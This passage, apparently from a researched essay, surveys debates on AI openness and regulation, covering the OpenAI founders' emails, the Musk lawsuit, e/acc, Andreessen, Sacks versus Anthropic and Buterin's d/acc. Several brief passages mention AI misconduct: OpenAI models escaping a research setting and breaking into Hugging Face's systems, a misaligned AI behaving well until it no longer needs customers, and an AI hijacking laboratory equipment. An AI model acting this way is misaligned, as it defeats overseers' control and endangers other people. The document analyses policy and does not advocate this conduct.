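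Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He called sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", and thought outsiders might spot dangers that a laboratory's own staff would rather not see. He also thought developers would have less reason to cut corners if they expected to share in the benefits whoever won. His conclusions were tentative and depend partly on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now has more reason to want openness, because it may bring the benefits of AI sooner.

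Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about openness. She thought many people were right to fear that a small group would build AGI and choose its values.

### What each side has to assume

| Issue | What the founders need | What would defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Rivals can keep up with the leader | One system wins before anyone can respond |
| Control | Most AIs do what their users want | Many AIs share a flaw, or none obeys |
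| Attack and defence | Defenders can stop most attacks | Some attack is cheap and almost unstoppable |
| Time for safety work | Developers can make AI safe while racing | Safety takes time or costs performance |
| Computing power | Ordinary users can run comparable systems | A few owners have far more hardware |

The founders' argument holds only if everything in the middle column is at least roughly true, so their critics need to establish only one entry in the right column. But if wide release is dangerous, somebody has to hold the technology instead, and the critics need a reason to trust that person or whoever is overseeing them. Alexander trusted the government. Bostrom thought robust global coordination might be easier with fewer parties involved, but a decentralist would object that this is how a world state begins.

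### The founders' private doubts

The founders' emails show that they had reservations about openness from the start. Musk's lawsuit made many of these emails public, and OpenAI published others in 2024 while fighting the suit, so they are not a neutral sample.

In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future". He also suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it whenever it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. They would keep discussing what to open-source and what to hold back. Musk agreed with all of it. The plan was to spread the use of AI widely but leave the rules to a very small committee. On 20 November Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release anything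 that might endanger humanity, three weeks before he told Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, largely accepted Alexander's reasoning about a fast takeoff and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

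The founders didn't keep this entirely secret. Brockman wrote in his draft for the fact-checker that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology, and on a later page about its mission, OpenAI predicted formal processes for doing so. But in reading "open" as he did, Sutskever abandoned the argument Altman had made to Levy. A share of the benefits may make people richer or healthier, but they need capable AIs of their own to stop a bad one. Bostrom had seen the difficulty too. He wrote that a laboratory might sensibly publish its research early on and stop later, but that openness it can reverse isn't a credible commitment to share advanced AI.

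The need for money and hardware also drew OpenAI away from its founding promise. In June 2017, Sutskever reported that the smallest cluster of machines that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown 10 to 100 times larger. In July, his list of what OpenAI needed to do included "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", whereas eighteen months earlier the founders had wanted many AIs of similar strength.

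### The fear of one man in control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and they began to argue about who would run it. In emails released by OpenAI (2024), Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He expected his influence to fall to about 25 percent on a board of sixteen. OpenAI says he also wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive.

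Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the proposed structure, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. The structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they doubted he would give up that control later, even if he now intended to. OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, would create one, but saw no sense in building a company that would let Musk do so instead. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks within minutes and resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

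The letter is good evidence that its writers sincerely feared concentrated power, since they risked losing their largest backer by sending it. They had relied on many AIs to check a bad one, but were now trying to design a board that could check a founder.

Crypto appears only briefly in this story. The founders considered raising money through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk refused in January 2018 because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by the non-profit.

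The race that Bostrom feared was already visible in February 2016, when Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would have to hire the best people or lose. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI made the race worse by becoming a credible rival to DeepMind and by publishing results that could help others catch up. The emails support the first claim better than the second, because the founders were competing for staff and computers, which they would have needed even if they had published nothing.

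By 2022 Altman also saw openness as a way to hold back competitors. In an email to the board that the lawsuit exposed and Willison (2026) quotes, he proposed releasing a model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company can therefore give a model away partly to keep rivals out, and that motive is relevant to the 2026 letter on open-weight models that OpenAI signed.

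### The lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning the mission to benefit humanity and turning the charity into a business. OpenAI replied that he had known about the plans and had wanted a for-profit company with himself in charge.

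Elon Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Schrager's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes how the verdict interrupted an expert witness who was tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

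The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide OpenAI's counter-charge that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. Musk vowed to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would find it difficult, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

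## The 2023 manifestos and the charge of regulatory capture

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was the best-known company in the field, so some technology investors concluded that it wanted the government's help against competitors. They were already impatient with talk of extinction, and over the following months they turned both complaints into a political programme that treats faster AI progress as a moral duty and most AI regulation as protection for large companies.

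### Effective accelerationism

The earliest known mention of e/acc is in a newsletter that four people published under pseudonyms in May 2022. The best known of them called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then ran a chip start-up called Extropic. The name e/acc plays on effective altruism, and the movement's members call people who want to slow AI down "decels". The movement also owes a good deal to the Extropians, who had resisted limits on technology thirty years earlier.

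Verdon starts from an idea proposed by Jeremy England, a physicist who studies the origin of life. England has proposed that matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and give off more of that energy. Verdon extends this to civilisation, arguing that markets and companies also grow by capturing energy and using it well, and that intelligence helps them find more. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He wants AGI soon because he thinks humanity can't climb far up the scale without it.

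Most people in the movement think the risk of extinction is negligible. They add that even if it were significant, competition would handle it better than a regulator could, because customers would abandon AIs that behaved badly. That might work for faults that customers notice and suffer from. But customers would have little reason to abandon an AI that helped them attack somebody else, and a misaligned AI could behave well until it no longer needed customers.

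Even if matter tends towards greater energy use, it doesn't follow that people should help it along. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and covered the planet with power stations would also rank high on the Kardashev scale. Some of the founders come close to accepting such an outcome. In an early statement of their principles, they disclaimed any special allegiance to biological life, and Verdon has entertained the idea that natural selection could lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. Buterin, who wants to speed up technology more selectively, debated Verdon in 2026.

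### Andreessen on whether AI could want to harm people

Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, in 1993, and in 2009 co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in both AI and crypto. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) rejected four fears about AI (that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality) but accepted a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things.

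He called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that evolution made animals fight to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also called the fear unscientific, asking what observation could falsify it, and compared the people who hold it to an apocalyptic cult.

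Andreessen's argument is weakest where it moves from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive and presumably feels no desire to win, but it reliably chooses moves that lead to winning, including taking its opponent's queen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about power requires only a system that plans well towards some end, not one with hatred, consciousness or a survival instinct. Andreessen gives no reason to think that planning requires life.

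In notes he added to a copy of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out another problem. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but when he turns to the risks, he treats AI as only code, which can't have such traits. Jacobs makes this criticism even though he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone.

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, and researchers can at least test whether AI systems do things their developers tried to prevent. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped the closed setting where the company was studying them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This counts against the claim that people control AI as they control any other program, though it doesn't show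 that any model would try to kill people.

### Greed as a protection against monopoly

Andreessen also argued, in response to people who fear concentrated power, that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody, so even greedy owners will spread it. His example was Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper cars. He expected AI companies to compete for the largest possible market too, as long as governments left the market free.

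In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) gave this argument a broader basis. He invoked Hayek's case against central planning and wrote that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over past inventions, though, and a company whose AI could do most kinds of work might keep a much larger share. A company can also rent its AI to a billion people and still control it by deciding what the AI refuses to do, raising the price, or cutting a customer off. Companies' greed is a good reason to expect that AI will be widely used, but not that its users will have a say in the rules.

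Much of the manifesto is about speed. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". People would die because of a delay if AI would have cured their diseases, and safety advocates sometimes forget them. But Andreessen didn't count the people who would die if haste caused a catastrophe, because he had dismissed that risk in June. Nobody can tell which policy saves more lives without estimating both numbers.

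Andreessen named @BasedBeffJezos, Verdon's account, first among the "patron saints" of his outlook. The two men support the same policy but start from nearly opposite beliefs. Andreessen insists that the machines work for people and always will, whereas Verdon is willing to imagine that they won't. Andreessen dislikes concentrated power, but he ended the June essay by urging companies and governments to drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance" (Guzman, 2023).

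### Baptists and bootleggers

The most influential part of the June essay was an old idea from economics. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that bootleggers profited from.

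Andreessen retold this as a story about Prohibition and applied it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. As evidence, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. He wrote that reformers had wanted to end the dominance of "too big to fail" banks, and that the same banks had since grown much larger.

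Two years later, a colleague at his firm, McCune (2025), wrote in *The Precautionary Empire* that more than a thousand small community banks had closed since Dodd-Frank because only the largest banks could afford enough lawyers to comply. That explanation is plausible, but the count alone doesn't establish it. The number of American banks had already more than halved between the mid-1980s and 2010, so many of those banks would probably have closed or merged anyway.

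Andreessen conceded that bootleggers can exploit a campaign "even when the Baptists are right". The theory therefore can't show whether AI is dangerous. If the Baptists are right, the sensible response is to write a law that bootleggers can't exploit. Andreessen also wrote that anyone who earns a salary or grant for promoting fear of AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard his own views are suspect too, because venture capitalists, as Fortune (2023) observed, stand to gain if their start-ups can challenge the leading companies.

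Altman denied wanting a cartel. According to Fortune, he told lawmakers in May 2023, "We don't wanna slow down smaller startups." That autumn, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued more broadly that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that some challengers to the big companies were themselves asking for government intervention.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

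The economic core of the capture argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $2 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million a year, but 0.02 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. If both had a profit margin of 10 percent before the law, the small firm would go from earning $1 million a year to losing $1 million, while the large firm's profit would fall from $1 billion to $998 million.

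Lawmakers can reverse this by exempting small firms. The table uses the same invented law with an exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Share lost without an exemption | Share lost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The small firm now has an advantage over the giant, and the burden is heaviest for a firm just above the revenue cut-off, *T*, which loses *F*/*T* of its revenue. That share is 0.4 percent with a cut-off of $500 million, which few firms would shrink to avoid, but 20 percent with a cut-off of $10 million, which would give a start-up a good reason to stop growing.

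An exemption of this kind leaves some problems unsolved. A start-up with no revenue might still train a very large model, so whether it is exempt could depend on whether the threshold is based on revenue or computation. An exempt firm might also rely on an open-weight model that a bigger developer can no longer release. Delays can also do more harm than compliance costs. If an agency has to approve each model, a start-up may run out of cash during a six-month wait that a large company could survive.

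On the other hand, anyone who wants to build the strongest models must already spend heavily on hardware. If a training run costs $500 million, a $2 million compliance cost adds 0.4 percent and will keep almost nobody out. The capture argument is therefore much stronger against a licence that officials can delay or refuse than against a duty to run tests and publish the results.

### How to recognise capture

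A company and a regulator can agree because both are right, so agreement alone is poor evidence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. They count it as capture only when the resulting rules put private welfare ahead of public welfare. To show that this had happened, a critic would want evidence such as:

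- drafts, emails or meeting records in which officials changed a rule at the company's request
- costs that fall more heavily on the company's rivals than on the company, once exemptions are counted
- a workable alternative that would have protected the public as well with less harm to competition, and that the company opposed
- a company that supports strict rules for others and resists them when they reach its own products.

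None of these is conclusive. For example, a company may ask for a change because the draft contained a mistake. But several together would be hard to explain as sincere agreement, and none requires guessing what an executive privately believes.

Capture can also weaken rules or prevent them. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried mainly about companies securing weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some public goals over others. This risk is awkward for a16z because McCune recommends that every body regulating new technology should include people who have helped build companies. They would bring useful knowledge, but appointing people from an industry to supervise it has long been a route to capture.

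### Many AIs and Little Tech

Balaji Srinivasan, formerly a partner at a16z and chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave a reason to care whether small developers survive. He thinks people who fear extinction imagine AI "monotheistically", as a single all-powerful being. He expects AI to be "polytheistic" instead, with many strong systems that different companies, countries and communities train to reflect their own values. These systems would limit one another, so none could rule.

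This resembles what Altman told Levy in 2015, but Altman was describing a plan that depended on OpenAI sharing its work, while Srinivasan is making a forecast. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, since several developers have models of similar strength. But it doesn't resolve Bostrom's doubt about whether competing AIs would protect humans. And if only a handful of companies can afford to train the strongest systems, the number of such systems will be small even without a licensing agency.

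In July 2024 a16z put small developers' interests at the centre of its politics with "The Little Tech Agenda". It credited start-ups, which it called "Little Tech", with America's technological supremacy. It complained that regulators were burdening these companies, favouring established ones, and blocking large firms from buying start-ups. It also objected to a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains.

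*The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) dismissed the programme as a wish list for investors. Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, argued that a16z wants light rules for crypto and AI because it owns crypto and AI companies, and that it makes political donations for the same reason. He didn't think its partners were real libertarians, since they also want the government to buy their companies' products.

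Karpf's best point is that someone who wanted to spread power would hardly campaign to make it easier for start-ups to sell themselves to Google or Microsoft, since those sales make investors rich and leave Big Tech bigger. His attack on a16z's motives, which resembles Andreessen's attack on AI safety researchers, proves less. A $2 million fixed cost takes 20 percent of a small firm's revenue whether or not the person pointing this out owns shares in it.

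### Sacks against Anthropic

The charge of capture became a government position in 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had "an incumbent advantage", according to the blog From the New World, which endorsed the speech. The pattern has exceptions, including the large AI companies that opposed California's safety bill in 2024.

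David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, directed the charge at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Sacks is a venture capitalist who worked with Thiel at PayPal. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee (2025) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

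The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal, and Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with yearly revenue under $500 million.

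That exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because SB 53 puts its main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spares start-ups. But Anthropic could afford almost any compliance cost, so its willingness to pay is weak evidence about its motives. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, according to figures Kahn cites, and $2 million is about 0.003 percent of that.

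Sacks later changed the accusation somewhat. By March 2026 he was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. On the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported that he allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. In Andreessen's terms, Anthropic might be a Baptist, a sincere supporter of regulation. A licensing system could still entrench the largest companies if its supporters were sincere, but "fear-mongering" would no longer describe their actions fairly.

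The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "utter nonsense", although Sacks noted that Amodei had not personally denied it. Amodei answered the wider criticism in a post on X, which Kahn summarises. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see every regulation as capture, while people outside their circle see regulation as a limit on corporate power, and that which view is right depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities.

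Amodei also disagreed with Andreessen about where monopoly comes from. He thinks AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running strong models takes so much computing. He argued that open-weight models help only in part, since people still need computers to run them. If he is right, repealing every AI law would leave most of the concentration in place. Regulation could still do harm, but defeating it wouldn't by itself give decentralists what they want.

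Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. He warned that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such limits. He said Amodei considered the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, whereas his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison supports safety standards better than it supports prior approval, because a restaurant doesn't need an inspector's permission for each new dish. In June, two months before this exchange, the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Washington was therefore already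 deciding who could use a leading AI system, without the agency Sacks opposed.

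## Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and his break with the Future of Life Institute

A month after Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded with his own programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has greatly benefited people and that delaying it does harm. He pointed to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the overall rise is far larger than the dips during the two world wars. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't find the right direction by themselves. He noted that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

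Buterin called his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He proposed speeding up the technologies that protect people, and choosing the ones that don't require a powerful authority to run them.

Unlike Andreessen, Buterin sees AI as a new kind of mind that could displace humans. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent. He also fears what a government could do with AI. Rulers of large empires could never watch everyone, so their opponents could usually regroup far away, but AI could make such surveillance possible. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worried that 500 officials, "or even a 5-person board", could similarly use AI to control a whole country.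 A dictator with a robot army would also no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order.

The essay appealed to people who agreed on little else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, observed that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had shared it approvingly. Buterin said this was because he had taken seriously both the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear of a totalitarian world government.

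### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical and digital. He then divides physical defense by scale, and digital defense by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

| Kind of defence | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
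| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, early detection, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hackers and other undisputed attackers | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
| Information | Scams, falsehoods and disputed claims | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when users across the political spectrum approve the correction. Buterin also relies on zero-knowledge proofs for cyber defence. These are a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing anything else. A citizen could use one to show a website that she holds a valid passport from a certain country without the site learning who she is.

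Buterin favours defence partly for political reasons. He argues that where attack is easy, people are more likely to end up ruled by whoever is strongest. Switzerland, in his view, has kept a weak central government largely because its mountains make it hard to invade.

He drew a related lesson from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding public-interest projects around Ethereum. After some of the money went to Twitter personalities, he proposed letting participants pay to reduce a project's share. Many people hated the idea. Buterin concluded that groups without a central authority are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, and that good defences are valuable because they reduce the need for punishment. If computers are secure, for example, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers.

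It isn't always clear which technologies count as defensive. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that nuclear powers have described their weapons as defensive, and that a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had already conceded that some technologies are ambiguous, but he thought the problem was no worse than the ambiguity at the edges of "freedom". That is a fair answer for air filters but a less satisfying one for AI itself, because a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to the people repairing it and the people breaking in.

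Nielsen also asked who would pay for safety. It is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they bought it, so markets supply too little. He wrote that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. A few investors have tried to help, including Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator. Inspired by Buterin's essay, it launched a programme for defensive companies, with the option to invest $250,000 in each.

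Buterin's own proposal is a mechanism he calls deep funding. Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third, and by how much, because people are bad at judging what a project is worth to humanity. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the mechanism gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. It might distribute money more fairly, but it still needs someone to provide the money.

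### What happens when one part is missing

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained why he wants defence, decentralization and acceleration together by taking away one at a time.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. That version may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group its supporters fear most. But if attack remains easier than defence, the world faces a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone taking power as its protector and never giving it up. It also does not address the risk of AIs displacing humans in general.

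Buterin argues that without decentralization, the authority in charge of safety may cause the disaster. Using Covid-19 as his example, he wrote that government-funded research that made viruses more dangerous may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but his point about the WHO doesn't depend on it. An authority that is wrong about how a disease spreads can mislead the whole world at once.

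If people agree to hold technology back, they lose its benefits, and whoever secretly breaks the agreement gets ahead. Buterin acknowledged that restraint sometimes works for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, and he later proposed a pause himself.

He also doubts that having many AIs would be enough to keep any one of them in check, which is what Srinivasan's "polytheistic" forecast suggests. Ethereum runs on thousands of computers, and its community tries to keep any one version of the software from controlling more than half the network. One program, Prysm, once had over 70 percent, and its share fell below 45 percent only because people campaigned to reduce it. Buterin fears that a similar balance among superintelligent AIs would be less stable, because once they were stronger than humans, no one could restore it.

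### Delay or monopoly

In November 2023 Buterin asked his followers whether they would prefer a single group to have a monopoly on highly advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or everyone to wait ten years for it. He ran polls on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body), making nine in all. Respondents chose delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

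The result is striking, but it is weak evidence of public opinion. Buterin acknowledged that each poll was small. Nielsen noted that people who follow the creator of a decentralized currency are bound to dislike central control. The nine polls are also not independent, because the same sort of person answered all of them and some people may have voted several times. The question also left out the option many decentralists would have preferred, releasing the technology to everyone now.

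The polls are better evidence about decentralists. If people hostile to central power prefer a ten-year delay to a monopoly, they may oppose licensing without opposing a slowdown. Buterin drew roughly this conclusion, suggesting that licensing schemes had met resistance because they would leave a powerful technology with a few companies. He wondered whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, with mandatory open source for whatever remained legal.

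### A thousand people who could cause a catastrophe

Much depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people or groups hold a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing one. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 63 percent.

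If defences stop nine attempts in ten, each holder's chance of succeeding falls to 0.01 percent and the yearly risk to about 9.5 percent. The table shows other combinations.

| Holders | Attempts that defences stop | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99 in 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | None | 1% | 9.5% |
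| 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Stopping nine attempts in ten only delays the trouble here, because the world runs the same risk over ten years that it would otherwise have run in one. If the technology spreads to ten times as many people in the meantime, the benefit disappears.

Defences that stop 99 attempts in 100 reduce the risk as much as taking the technology away from 990 of the 1,000 holders. This is central to the case for d/acc because it suggests that better defences could make a society as safe as a near-monopoly would. Under a near-monopoly, one of the ten remaining holders could also use the technology to rule everyone else, a danger the table leaves out.

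The example favours defenders in one respect, because it treats the share of attempts they stop as fixed, whereas real attackers look for whatever the defences miss.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered the possibility that no defence works against some technologies. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon from a few common materials. Cities could hardly have survived, since some people would have used it.

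Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome destruction. Bostrom thought that much stronger preventive policing and global governance could stabilise such a world. As an example of such policing, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads encrypted video and sound for computers to interpret. Buterin quotes this scenario as an extreme example of safety without decentralization.

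Among the thousand holders, Bostrom's remedy reduces the number who can act, while d/acc reduces the number of attempts that succeed. d/acc can't do this if a technology defeats every defence. Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for technologies that are trivially easy to make and could ruin civilisation. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he considers it a good start that misses the main long-term problem, how to avoid discovering them. He suspects that the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is for nobody to know it.

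Two considerations favour Buterin. First, some defences work against threats nobody has yet imagined. For example, a good air filter removes airborne viruses whoever designed them. Second, the people running a global surveillance system might invent a technology that destroys civilisation (Bostrom's "black ball"), perhaps in a secret military laboratory, or use the system to make their own rule permanent. These points make Bostrom's remedy look dangerous, but they don't make the world less vulnerable. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, so d/acc is a reasonable bet, but its supporters ought to admit that it might fail.

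### If there are only a few years left

Buterin said the best objection to his first essay came from AI safety advocates. They told him his defences would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones. The objection has gained force since. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) wrote that AI had gone in two years from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

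In his 2025 essay, Buterin considered what he would support if AI risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He was wary of rules that fit only today's technology, and thought California's SB 1047 bill had this flaw. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt their own militaries from AI rules.

His first choice was liability, which lets people sue for harm. He would put it mainly on users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would demand systems that follow their intentions closely. Some users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for developers and for companies that run AI services. He also suggested holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone with dangerous equipment would have a reason to secure it. If an AI took over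 a laboratory's machines to make a virus, for example, the laboratory would owe damages for leaving them unprotected.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms, though. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it faces the same penalty for a disaster that does a thousand times its assets in damage as for one that just bankrupts it, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

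For a world that needed something stronger, Buterin proposed the ability to cut worldwide computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He calls this a "soft pause". It could work as follows:

1. Manufacturers build a tamper-resistant chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish digital signatures. At least one of the three has no military ties.
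3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three.
4. If any body withholds its signature, all the hardware stops.

The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies couldn't keep one company's machines running without keeping everyone's running. Buterin valued this because it would make it hard to exempt armies. He expected the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers. He also thought a year or two of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

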